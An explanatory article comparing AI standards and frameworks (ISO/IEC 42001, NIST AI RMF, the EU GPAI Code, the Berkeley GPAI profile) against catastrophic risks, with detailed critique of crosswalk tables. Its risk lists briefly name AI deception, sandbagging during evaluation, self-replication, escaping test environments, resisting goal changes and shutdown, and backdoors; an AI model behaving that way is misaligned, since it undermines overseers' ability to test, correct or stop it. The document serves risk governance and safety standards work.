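# Gap Analyses of AI Standards Against Frontier and Catastrophic Risks

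## What is being checked, and against which risks

An AI standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of building, testing or managing AI systems. A gap analysis compares a standard with a list of issues it should address and records what is missing. Several research groups have checked standards against the gravest harms of advanced AI, such as a terrorist using a chatbot to make a biological weapon, a large automated cyber-attack, or an AI system that its operators can no longer correct or switch off. These harms mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models at a given time. A GPAI model can perform many kinds of task, and developers can build it into many products.

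Gap analyses matter because regulators and customers often accept conformity with a standard as evidence that a company manages its risks well. If the standard leaves out the gravest risks, conformity is little evidence that the company manages those risks. The findings of a gap analysis depend on the kind of document it reviews and the list of risks it checks the document against, and the published studies differ on both.

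### Kinds of document

A formal standard is a document that a recognised standards body adopts by consensus. For AI, the main bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint subcommittee, JTC 1/SC 42. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC do similar work and are writing standards to support the European Union's AI Act. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) describes how the ISO/IEC system works. Each national delegation has an equal vote. Members, rather than ISO or IEC themselves, propose new work in response to market need, and work begins once a proposal is approved. Committees usually revise a standard every five years but can start sooner. ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, so researchers often have to buy one before they can check it. Following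 a standard is mostly voluntary, but lawmakers can make it binding by referring to it in regulation.

A clause is a numbered provision in a standard. In a clause, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A requirement is a condition of complying with the standard and is not in itself a legal obligation. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), for example, uses "shall" throughout but is voluntary. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, in *The Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, an organisation may ignore the code, but one that chooses to comply must follow every "shall".

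A voluntary government framework comes from a public agency, which may consult widely but decides the final text itself. The best known for AI is the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (the NIST AI RMF). It lists outcomes and lets each organisation decide how far to pursue them.

A profile is a supplement that adapts a general framework to one kind of system or use, and anyone can write one. Barrett, Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote one for GPAI models, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). They explain that "should" in the profile marks their own recommendation, not a standards body's.

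A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's own policy on severe risks. It usually commits the company to specific safeguards if a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. They add that most of this activity is voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into legal requirements. Because a company writes, applies and can rewrite its own framework, a gap in it is quicker to close or reopen than a gap in an ISO standard.

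The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fits none of these kinds exactly. It is a voluntary text under Article 56 of the AI Act. Developers who sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance, although the introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that adherence is not conclusive evidence. Those who sign the safety and security chapter commit to adopting a frontier safety framework whose contents the chapter partly specifies. Gap analyses tend to measure other documents against the Code rather than review the Code itself.

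### The documents most often checked

Five general documents come up again and again.

ISO 31000 is the broadest of them. It gives guidelines for managing any type of risk, in any sector, at any point in an organisation's life (ISO, 2018), and has no AI content. It covers risk "faced by organizations", whereas catastrophic harm falls largely on people outside the organisation. A company may count harm to the public among its own risks, but it can customise the guidelines, so the choice is its own. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition on 5 October 2023 and is now revising it. Comments on the committee draft have closed, a stage ISO dates to 1 March 2026.

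ISO/IEC Guide 51 (third edition, 2014) gives standards writers guidance on including safety in standards for products, processes or services. It treats harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment, risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and safety as freedom from intolerable risk. Guide 51 starts from the person who could get hurt, whereas ISO 31000 starts from the organisation and its objectives.

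ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies ISO 31000 to AI. It keeps the general risk management process and adds guidance specific to AI systems, including on their sources of risk. Because it contains only guidance, organisations cannot be certified against it. Barrett and colleagues treat it and the NIST AI RMF as the two possible foundations for their profile.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, that is, the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation directs its work with AI. ISO/IEC (2023) present it as the world's first such standard. It applies to organisations that provide or use AI-based products or services. The British standards body, BSI, describes it in *ISO/IEC 42001* as certifiable, meaning that an auditor can inspect an organisation and attest that it meets the standard. Its status in Europe is changing, and catalogue entries differ. The Slovenian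 standards institute's entry, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), gives 7 May 2026 as the publication date of the national version of EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. The entry for the European draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, still lists the text as unpublished and out for enquiry. The Slovenian record is probably the more recent, since a national body publishes a European standard only after CEN has adopted it.

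The NIST AI RMF 1.0, published in January 2023, has four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and responsibilities; Map covers identifying risks in context; Measure covers assessing how trustworthy a system is; and Manage covers decisions to prioritise, avoid, mitigate or accept a risk. Each function is split into categories and subcategories with labels such as Map 5.1, which profile writers can use to structure their own documents. Unlike most general documents, the framework explicitly mentions catastrophic risks. Where they are present, it recommends that development and deployment "cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage them sufficiently. It does not define which risks count as catastrophic or explain how to determine whether they are present.

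### Clauses that organise and clauses that test

That last omission reflects a distinction that much gap analysis depends on, between clauses that require an organisation to have something in place, such as a policy, a responsible person or a review procedure, and clauses that specify what must be measured or set a limit. ISO/IEC 42001 consists largely of the first kind. The contents list of the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), includes headings such as "Understanding the organization and its context", "Leadership and commitment" and "AI policy". An auditor checking such a clause looks for evidence that the policy exists and that managers support it. The organisation decides what, if anything, to include in the policy about biological weapons.

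The EU Code contains both kinds. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, Measure 8.1 has developers assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk to a committee or an independent body, and Measure 8.3 asks them to promote "a healthy risk culture". One suggested sign of such a culture is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns. Measure 9.3, by contrast, sets reporting deadlines, so compliance can be checked against dates. If a model's involvement leads to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer must send the authorities an initial report within two days of learning of that involvement. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

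The rules on model evaluation in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the Code's chapter on severe risks, lie somewhere in between. Evaluators must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant malicious user could, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is similarly safe to an earlier one or a proper search finds nobody qualified. These rules constrain how a company tests, but they set no ceiling on what the model may be able to do, because each developer writes its own criteria for an acceptable level of risk. The Code is the most specific of these documents, but its hard numbers cover only time and procedure.

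Clauses about how a company organises its risk management are still useful, because a company with nobody in charge of risk is unlikely to act on a worrying test result. But a company could apparently satisfy every heading in a management-system standard without testing whether its model helps a novice make a nerve agent. Each study decides for itself whether a general duty to assess risk is enough to mark such a standard as "addressing" dangerous capabilities.

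### Three lists of grave risks

Gap analyses differ as much in the risks they check against as in the documents they check. Three risk taxonomies, or organised lists of risks, cover most of those risks.

The shortest is in the EU Code. AI Act law defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced GPAI models, with a significant impact on the Union market and a capacity to spread at scale. Working from that definition, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* specifies four:

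1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm, which takes in accidents as well as attacks. A model contributes if it significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly raises the damage they could do.
2. Loss of control, where people lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably. Possible origins include deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and autonomous work on building better AI.
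3. Cyber offence, limited to large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure.
4. Harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must always assess these four risks and must also look for others their model might pose. The Code gives many examples of these other risks, from major accidents to concentration of power.

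The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected from many existing taxonomies and sorted into domains and subdomains. An MIT mapping study later used it to score governance documents. Subdomain 4.2, part of the domain on malicious actors, covers people's use of AI for cyber-attacks, weapons development or use, and mass harm. Subdomain 7.1 covers AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. Subdomain 7.2 covers AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons development, cyber offence or the ability to copy itself.

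Barrett and colleagues list factors that could lead to "significant, severe, or catastrophic harms". The summary version has six: correlated bias and discrimination; damage to societal trust or democratic processes; correlated robustness failures; the ability to provide information for CBRN or cyber weapons; the ability to manipulate or deceive people; and loss of understanding and control, such as when a system escapes its test environment and replicates on another computer. The full guidance under Map 5.1 also includes disruption of labour markets, badly specified goals, systems that improve their own algorithms, and situational awareness (a model's knowledge that it is an AI and perhaps that it is being tested). They expect greater harm where more factors are present, especially if the factors compound. They acknowledge that their topics overlap and are not exhaustive.

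| Harm | *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | MIT subdomains 4.2, 7.1, 7.2 | Barrett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Specified risk, accidents included | 4.2 as misuse; 7.2 as a capability | One factor, shared with cyber |
| Cyber-attack | Specified risk, if large-scale and sophisticated | 4.2 as misuse; 7.2 as a capability | One factor, shared with CBRN |
| Manipulation | Specified risk | 7.2, as a capability | One factor, plus another for trust and democracy |
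| Loss of control | Specified risk | 7.1, and partly 7.2 | One factor |
| Correlated failures | Not specified; cascading effects appear as a contributing trait | Outside all three | Two factors, on robustness and on bias |

The lists differ partly in what they count. The Code lists possible harms, the Berkeley group lists conditions that make severe harm more likely, and the MIT entries mix an act of misuse, a conflict of goals and a property of the model. Suppose a standard required developers to test whether a model can help design a pathogen. Under the Code, this requirement bears on CBRN harm. Under the MIT scheme, it fits 7.2 best, and a strict reader might give it no credit under 4.2 because it does not stop anyone from misusing the model. A clause on detecting deception is even harder to place, because the Code treats deception both as a possible source of loss of control and as a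 means of manipulation. One clause could therefore earn credit twice.

### Correlated failures

A correlated failure strikes many systems at once for the same reason. If hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on one model, an input that makes it fail in one place may make it fail in all of them at once. This can happen without malice, an unusually capable model or a loss of human control. Barrett and colleagues include such robustness failures, across critical infrastructure and other high-stakes uses, among their severe-harm factors, along with bias that affects a large part of a population in the same direction.

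Correlated failure is not one of the Code's four risks because the law requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the danger in a correlated failure comes mainly from how many people depend on the model. The supporting lists in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* do include related items. A capacity to trigger chain reactions is one of six traits that can contribute to a risk being systemic, and the potential sources of risk include unreliable performance, the number of business users and interactions with other AI systems. A conscientious developer could identify correlated failure from these lists, but would still have to argue that the risk is specific to the most advanced models.

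Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, think the law has this wrong. In finance, where the term comes from, systemic risk lies in the interaction of institutions: one bank's failure brings down others. A definition tied to the abilities of single models, they argue, contradicts decades of that research. They distinguish four levels at which AI can create systemic risk:

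- one model in such wide use that its errors spread everywhere;
- several models, trained on similar data or with similar designs, that fail together;
- AI embedded in large online platforms;
- AI embedded in institutions such as police forces or financial firms.

Capability matters little at any of these levels, and a modest model embedded in critical infrastructure could pose more systemic risk than a highly capable one with few users. This seems right about systemic risk in general, but the narrower definition can be defended on practical grounds because it limits demanding duties to a small number of developers who can test for dangerous capabilities. The Berkeley group can use a wider list because its list imposes no legal duties.

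A gap analysis that uses only the Code's four risks, or only MIT subdomains 4.2, 7.1 and 7.2, cannot report a gap on correlated failures, however large. Other parts of the MIT repository, such as those on robustness, might catch it. The Berkeley list biases a study toward overstating coverage of severe harm, because a general standard with a decent clause on discrimination could earn partial credit while having nothing on weapons or loss of control.

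### What standards bodies had covered by 2024, and since

In a 2024 paper, Fort examined what AI safety institutes could contribute. These are state-backed technical bodies, such as those in the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, and some of them test advanced models themselves. Fort sorted standards by purpose: terminology, process and management, measurement, product testing and performance, and interfaces between systems. Standards bodies had so far written mostly about terminology, and about AI in general rather than frontier safety. Attention had only recently begun to shift to process and management, with the ISO/IEC guidance on risk and the NIST AI RMF. Some standards existed for measurement, testing and interfaces, but much work remained. Fort's suggestions for frontier standards included independent scrutiny by outside experts, deployment protocols, and monitoring for new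 information about a model's capabilities. The paper is a short policy overview, not a clause-by-clause review, so its finding is best read as an informed description of the field in August 2024.

In January 2025 the Berkeley group's new version expanded its treatment of sandbagging, situational awareness and manipulation. That month the UK government also published its AI security code as the basis for a global standard at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. The code deals with attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned training data and hidden instructions in a model's input, so it covers only a small part of frontier risk. The EU Code followed in July 2025 with detailed provisions on outside evaluation and on monitoring models after release, both close to what Fort had asked for. In February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten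 to outrun oversight* (2026), Berkeley researchers added a 67-page profile for AI agents, which are systems that act with some independence.

Most of this movement took place outside the formal consensus bodies. Universities, governments, expert drafters and companies wrote the texts that explicitly address dangerous capabilities. Inside the formal system, the visible changes are the revision of ISO 31000 and the European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001, which extends the use of a management-system standard without changing what it covers. According to ISO, the committee revising ISO 31000 also has an ad hoc group on societal risk management. The group's work could eventually widen the guideline, which has so far concerned risks to organisations, but ad hoc groups explore subjects and do not issue standards. Other projects in SC 42 may come closer to frontier risks. At the pace Fort describes,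 a proposal that began after the 2024 paper could easily still be in draft.

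## Crosswalks that pair one standard with another

Many organisations have to follow more than one AI framework, and a crosswalk helps them reuse their work. It is a table that pairs each provision of document A with its nearest counterpart in document B, with a blank where nothing in B comes close. Gap analysts look for these blanks because each marks something in A that B may lack.

### Who made the tables, and from which edition

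NIST hosts crosswalks between the AI RMF and other documents. Its *Crosswalk Documents* page lists Microsoft as the provider of the table for ISO/IEC 42001. NIST made the first table for ISO/IEC 23894, which the AI committee of INCITS, a US standards organisation, later replaced. The committee also supplied a table for ISO/IEC 42005, which covers assessing the impact of AI systems.

| AI RMF paired with | Provider | Date | Edition of the ISO/IEC text | Level of the AI RMF |
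|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Microsoft | Not listed | Final draft | 72 subcategories |
| ISO/IEC 23894, first table | NIST | January 2023 | Final draft | Four functions |
| ISO/IEC 23894, revised table | INCITS/AI | August 2025 | Published 2023 edition | Four functions |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | INCITS/AI | August 2025 | Draft | Categories |

Three of the four tables are based on drafts. The heading of the 42001 table on NIST's site names the final draft, not the first edition, which ISO/IEC published in December 2023. The difference probably matters little, because changes after a final draft are normally editorial. NIST's table for ISO/IEC 42005 uses an earlier kind of draft, to which a committee can still make substantive changes.

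The 42001 table also contains mismatched numbers and labels. It labels entry B.3.2 "Management review inputs" beside Govern 3.2 but "AI roles and responsibilities" elsewhere. Beside Map 1.4, it labels B.2.2, the entry on AI policy, "Customers". A reader would have to buy the ISO standard to check whether the number or the label is wrong. To list a crosswalk, NIST requires it to be accurate about the AI RMF but does not mention accuracy about the other document, which may be how the errors got through. NIST also warns that listing a crosswalk does not imply that either document comprehensively covers the other.

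The two tables for ISO/IEC 23894 give a rough idea of how much a crosswalk depends on who does the mapping. The AI RMF stayed the same between them, and the ISO text only went from final draft to publication. NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023) has no entry for clause 5.6, on evaluation, or clause 6.4.4, on risk evaluation. The revised table on NIST's site puts 5.6 under both Govern and Manage, and 6.4.4 under Measure.

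A note in the revised table lists clause 6.2, on communication and consultation, as having no counterpart in the AI RMF. This is debatable, because the same table pairs clause 5.4.5, on *establishing* communication and consultation, with Govern. Govern 5.1 also covers collecting and using feedback from people outside the team that built the system, which seems much like consultation.

Both tables work at the level of the four functions, and a function as broad as Govern will almost certainly match something. The 42001 table goes down to the 72 subcategories, so it is more likely to reveal gaps.

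### What a recorded pair tells the reader

Even a fine-grained crosswalk records only that two provisions are related. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out a method that NIST uses for cybersecurity and privacy documents, and ranks the crosswalk as the least informative style of mapping. In a more precise style, based on set theory, the mapper decides whether provision A is equal to B, a subset of B (B contains everything in A and more), a superset of B, partly overlapping with B, or unrelated to B.

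The mapper also states the grounds for the judgement, because the answer can change with them. Scarfone and colleagues compare two nearly identical provisions on managing identities and credentials, one of which refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The provisions only overlap in wording, but they are equal in meaning if "users" in one document means the same as "individuals" in the other. The mapper can also compare what happens when somebody carries out each provision.

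The 42001 table doesn't record how the items in each pair are related or why they were paired, so readers have to work this out themselves. Two of its rows pair items that differ considerably.

Govern 1.6 calls for mechanisms to "inventory AI systems", which should be "resourced according to organizational risk priorities". The table pairs it with five entries, B.4.2 to B.4.6, on resource documentation, data, tooling, computing and human resources. An inventory lists the AI systems an organisation has, while the B.4 entries, judging by their titles, concern what goes into a system. A developer could keep careful records of the data, chips and staff behind its main product and still have no list that includes an experimental model running on an internal server. Govern 1.6 and the B.4 entries therefore overlap in part at most. The word "resource" may explain the match, but in Govern 1.6 it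 refers to the means for keeping the inventory, and in B.4 to the inputs to an AI system.

Govern 1.7 calls for procedures to decommission AI systems safely, without increasing risk or damaging the organisation's trustworthiness. Its only counterpart in the table is B.6.2.6, on operation and monitoring. Aviso Consultancy's *AI system operation and monitoring* lists the minimum content of that control as system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. An organisation could do all of these with no plan for retiring a system. Other provisions of ISO/IEC 42001 may bear on retirement, but the table does not point to them. The lack of a retirement plan is serious for a frontier model because anyone with a copy of the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can keep running it after the developer has withdrawn it.

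Manage 2.4 is more directly relevant to loss of control. It calls for ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes do not fit their intended use. Its four counterparts in the table concern intended use, information for users, technical documentation, and processes for responsible design and development. Judging by their titles, none of the four requires a reliable off switch, though any of them might lead a careful developer to build one.

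However, all 72 subcategories, including these three, have at least one counterpart, so an analyst who looked only for blank rows would conclude that ISO/IEC 42001 covers the whole AI RMF. A subcategory with many counterparts may still be poorly matched. Measure 2.7, on evaluating the security and resilience of AI systems, has seven, including roles and responsibilities and alignment with other company policies, but none has "security" in its title. Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording only the strongest direct relationships, because a mapping full of tenuous ones loses its value.

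### Guidance or requirement

Most of the pairs in the 42001 table also point to guidance. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists controls, and Annex B explains how to implement them. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that sells AI assurance audits, counts 281 pairs in the table. Of these, 202 point to Annex B, 79 to the main clauses and none to Annex A, which certification auditors work through.

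Annexes A and B use corresponding numbers, so a reader can usually get from B.6.2.6 to A.6.2.6. But not all Annex A controls are mandatory. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained*, organisations determine which of them apply to their own risks. A company could therefore hold a certificate while leaving out a control that the crosswalk matches to an AI RMF outcome.

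A public crosswalk that starts from Annex A does exist, so Tesseract Academy's title is overstated. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) pairs the Annex A controls with AI Verify, Singapore's framework for testing AI systems and how organisations manage them. It is coarser than the 42001 table and matches whole groups of controls at a time. For example, it matches all five resource controls in A.4 to a single AI Verify item, 12.1.

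Joining this table to another produces odd results. In the crosswalk between the AI RMF and AI Verify, NIST (2023) lists item 12.1 under the category Govern 1, which includes safe decommissioning. Joining the two tables would therefore relate a control on human resources to retiring an AI system. Scarfone and colleagues warn against assuming that a relationship between A and B carries over to one between B and C.

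### Coverage depends on direction

A crosswalk produces a coverage figure when it uses one document's provisions as a checklist for the other. Swapping the two documents can change the figure a great deal.

In an invented example, document A has 20 provisions and document B has 50. Starting from A, a mapper finds counterparts in B for 15 of A's provisions, so B covers 15/20, or 75%, of A. Those 15 provisions match only ten different provisions in B, because five in B each match two in A and another five each match one. A therefore covers 10/50, or 20%, of B.

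Both percentages come from the same pairs. An organisation that already follows B has done most of the work for A, while one that follows A still has most of B left to do. Describing the documents only as "75% aligned" would mislead the second organisation. The 20% might be too low, because the mapper never searched from B's side. Scarfone and colleagues suggest also examining pairs in the opposite direction, even when mapping in only one, because this sometimes reveals relationships the mapper missed.

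The 42001 table shows a mild version of the same effect. It matches all 72 AI RMF outcomes but omits at least one ISO clause. Clause 4.2, on the needs and expectations of interested parties, is in the contents list of Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) but not in the table. Since the AI RMF has several outcomes on outside feedback, the omission looks more like an oversight than a real gap.

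The asymmetry between the AI RMF and AI Verify is more substantial. NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority built that crosswalk by comparing the two frameworks down to individual processes. An AI RMF category such as Govern 1 has counterparts in AI Verify on topics from transparency to data governance. Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* says the crosswalk omits AI Verify's technical tests, such as those for robustness, because the AI RMF has no testing toolkit to pair them with. These tests can still help an organisation achieve AI RMF outcomes on explainability and fairness. They are also the part of AI Verify that measures a model's behaviour, and a reader who starts from the AI RMF would not see that they are missing.

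### Comparing several frameworks under one set of headings

Another approach is to sort several documents under a shared outline. In a paper for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy organisation, West, Hubbard and Friedman used the four functions of the AI RMF as headings and compared frameworks under each, in varying depth. Mitchell (2025) reported on the paper on 10 March that year in *Tech group provides ‘crosswalk analysis’ of AI governance frameworks*.

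West and colleagues divided the documents into two groups. The "micro-level" operational frameworks were ISO/IEC 42001, AI Verify and the AI RMF itself. The "macro-level" governance documents were the Bletchley Declaration (a statement on AI safety that governments signed at a 2023 summit), White House executive orders and related actions, and the Secure by Design principles for building security into products. They found that the frameworks' approaches to risk have much in common, but that the two groups differ in focus, scope and audience. They concluded that the documents complement each other, with guidance that ranges from ethical governance to system testing and formal certification.

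That conclusion is reasonable for an organisation choosing which frameworks to use together, because a certifiable management system and a set of tests do different jobs. It is much less informative about grave risks. The comparison took its headings from the AI RMF, which was also one of the documents compared, so the AI RMF was bound to fit them. A danger that the four functions do not single out has no heading of its own to show readers that it is missing. West and colleagues recommend that framework writers address "novel risks in both frontier and mainstream AI", so they evidently thought that gaps remained, but their executive summary does not specify those risks.

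### When both documents omit the same risk

Crosswalks between two general frameworks have the same gap, even where the provisions match closely. Map 5.1 in the AI RMF concerns documenting the likelihood and magnitude of "each identified impact". Its counterparts in ISO/IEC 42001 are the clause on AI risk assessment and the guidance on the impact assessment process. This is one of the closest matches in the table, but both frameworks let the organisation decide which impacts to identify, and neither requires it to consider weapons.

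No specific catastrophic risk appears in the 42001 table. The AI RMF advises halting work where catastrophic risks are present, but this advice has no row because it is not one of the numbered subcategories. The closest subcategory is Manage 1.1, a decision on whether development or deployment should proceed. Its counterparts in 42001 concern responsible use, intended use, responsible design, and verification.

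The 2023 crosswalk between the AI RMF and AI Verify was also limited by the kind of AI that AI Verify covered. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, AI Verify was then built for supervised learning models, which learn to classify or predict from labelled examples, and not for generative systems. The crosswalk could therefore show little about whether either document dealt with a chatbot that helps people make weapons, no matter how many items matched.

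If standard B were a word-for-word copy of standard A, a crosswalk between them would show 100% coverage in both directions, even if neither standard mentioned biological weapons. Finding that gap requires a list of risks drawn up independently of both standards.

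## The Berkeley profile: adding catastrophic risk to a general framework

Researchers at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, went through the NIST AI RMF one subcategory at a time with their own list of grave risks and wrote down what else the developer of a general-purpose model would need. The resulting profile also serves as a gap analysis, because the researchers made most of the additions where they judged the framework's own text insufficient.

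### From advice to NIST to version 1.1

The project began while NIST was still drafting the framework. A 2021 NIST concept paper listed "catastrophic risks to society" among the challenges of managing AI. NIST wanted guidance that developers could act on, but so far it had only high-level principles for catastrophic risks. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) assumed that NIST lacked the resources to write detailed guidance on these risks for the first edition, so they drafted some in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* and offered it to the agency.

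The draft covered four subjects: unintended uses and misuse, catastrophic factors in risk assessments, human rights, and reporting on risks and incidents. The team recommended text for the first edition only if it met all their criteria. Developers had to find it clear and affordable. It had to draw on established practices, fit existing standards and company risk systems, and stay usable for about ten years. An auditor or programmer had to be able to check whether an organisation had followed it, even if nobody could yet measure the underlying risk. The team also had to be able to draft it with little outside help. Subjects that failed any criterion went onto a roadmap for later.

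These tests make sense for getting text into an official document, but they favour subjects on which good practice already exists. The team left some of the hardest problems as ideas for later work, including how to measure whether a system's behaviour matches its designers' goals and how much potential it has to improve itself. Both matter a great deal for loss of control. The 2022 draft therefore shows which gaps the team could fill at the time, which may not have been the most dangerous ones.

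The main item on the roadmap was a profile for general-purpose AI. NIST released the AI RMF in January 2023, and Barrett and colleagues revised their paper the following month. They credited the framework with prompting organisations to consider risks to society as a whole, but thought it treated catastrophic risk more as a challenge than as a subject for detailed guidance. The group published version 1.0 of its profile in 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025.

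The profile still uses one part of the 2022 paper, a scale for rating how large an AI system's impact could be. The scale closely follows a table in NIST's guide to risk assessment. The team changed "Nation" to "Nation or society as a whole" and added a list of factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences. Much of the profile likewise keeps NIST's structure and adds what the team thinks is missing.

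For version 1.1, the group shifted its focus from finished AI systems to the models underneath them. It also added material on protecting model weights, auditing training data, and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) that developers may be unable to remove. *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* describes version 1.1 as the first annual update. It comes from CITRIS, a research institute whose policy lab is directed by one of the profile's co-authors. A second update would have been due in early 2026, but none seems to have come out. The preprint of version 1.1, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI* (2025), dates from 30 June 2025 and has apparently not been revised.

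### How the additions fit into the framework

The profile has one table for each function of the AI RMF, with a row for each subcategory. Each row gives NIST's wording, guidance for GPAI developers, and further reading. The guidance mixes the team's own text with excerpts from NIST's Playbook, a companion to the AI RMF that suggests actions for each subcategory, and from NIST's profile for generative AI, which the team drew on for version 1.1.

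Barrett and colleagues hold that all areas of the AI RMF apply at least partly to GPAI models, so they remove none of them. For a few subcategories, such as Map 1.4 on the business value of a system, they say they have no guidance of their own to add. For others, such as Govern 2.2 on staff training, the middle column contains only excerpts from NIST.

The Berkeley profile bases its guidance on published research, industry practice, comments from stakeholders and "ultimately our own judgment". The industry examples include the list of possible misuses that OpenAI published with its GPT-2 model in 2019, and a licence that Hugging Face and the BigScience project used to forbid various misuses of their BLOOM model. The profile is mainly for developers of the largest models, including companies that publish their model weights and companies that keep a model entirely in-house. In-house models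 are covered because anyone with access to one could misuse it too.

The team gives high priority to 11 of the 72 subcategories and treats the guidance on them as the minimum for anyone using the profile.

| Subcategory | What the AI RMF asks for | What the profile adds |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 2.1 | Clear, documented roles and lines of communication for AI risk | Each organisation in the supply chain takes on the risks it is best placed to assess or reduce |
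| Govern 4.2 | Teams document risks and impacts and communicate them more widely | Reports cover factors that could lead to catastrophe, such as correlated failures and badly specified goals |
| Map 1.1 | An understanding of intended purposes, beneficial uses, laws, settings and impacts | Developers also identify foreseeable misuse, including help with CBRN or cyber weapons |
| Map 1.5 | The organisation determines and documents its risk tolerance | Thresholds for unacceptable risk, with a suggested margin of safety |
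| Map 5.1 | A record of the likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact | A rating scale that reaches "catastrophic", and a list of factors that make severe harm more likely |
| Measure 1.1 | Methods for measuring risks, starting with the most significant | Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) to find dangerous capabilities |
| Measure 3.2 | Ways to track risks that are hard to measure | A risk register, and monitoring for new capabilities after release |
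| Manage 1.1 | A decision on whether development or deployment should proceed | A check on catastrophic potential and risk thresholds before each major stage or investment |
| Manage 1.3 | Planned responses to high-priority risks | Training in limited steps, with tests after each, and tight limits on what a system can access |
| Manage 2.3 | Procedures for responding to a previously unknown risk | Excerpts from NIST's other documents, with no new guidance from the team |
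| Manage 2.4 | Ways to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system | Phased release, and access through an interface that the developer controls |

Map 1.1 shows why a general framework needs adjusting for general-purpose models. A tool that reads X-rays has an intended purpose, and its developer can list where people will use it. A GPAI model has no single purpose, so a list of intended uses is a poor guide to what people will do with it. The profile therefore covers uses the developer does not want. Under Govern 1.5, the profile recommends starting this work at the design stage and repeating it at key milestones, or at least once a year.

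Govern 2.1 of the AI RMF asks an organisation to make its own staff's roles clear. Barrett and colleagues add a principle for dividing work between organisations, under which a company takes on a task if it has enough information or ability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the chain. For example, a hospital that builds a triage assistant on another company's model knows its patients but cannot inspect the training data. The hospital would therefore assess risks specific to triage, and the model's developer would test for dangerous capabilities and pass on what the hospital needs to know.

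The longest additions concern testing. Measure 1.1 in the AI RMF leaves the choice of methods to the organisation, while the Berkeley team specifies what red-teams should look for in a frontier model, including cyber-attack skills, potential for biological, chemical and radiological harm, and the ability to replicate itself. The team recommends testing an early version of the model and then the final one, because later training can introduce new problems. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, testers should also check whether outsiders could remove the safeguards through further training. The team cites Anthropic's estimate that experts need more than 100 hours with a model to understand its abilities in one field.

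In Manage 1.3, the profile advises developers to increase the computing power used to train frontier models by, for example, no more than three times at each step, and to test after each one. It is hard to predict what a larger model will be able to do, and small steps give testers a chance to notice a dangerous ability while it is still weak. A developer who wanted to increase computing power 30-fold would need at least four steps (3, 9, 27 and then 30 times the original), with three rounds of testing before the last. However, the threefold limit is only an example, so a developer could take tenfold steps, still claim to be scaling up incrementally, and test only twice.

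### When "catastrophic risks are present"

The AI RMF advises stopping work where risk is unacceptable, such as when catastrophic risks are present, "significant negative impacts are imminent" or "severe harms are actually occurring".

The condition on catastrophic risk is the hardest to apply. People can observe harm that is occurring and at least forecast harm that is imminent, but a risk is only a possibility, so it is unclear what it means for one to be "present". If any chance of catastrophe counts, the passage could require developers to stop work on almost every frontier model, since they can rarely rule catastrophe out. If the catastrophe has to be likely and close, the phrase adds little to "imminent". The passage doesn't specify a probability or a scale of harm. Work can resume once the risks can be "sufficiently managed", which is equally vague. A company could add a filter to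 its chatbot and declare the problem solved. NIST's own profile for generative AI refers instead to cases where "large-scale risks could occur", which seems an even lower bar and is no easier to apply.

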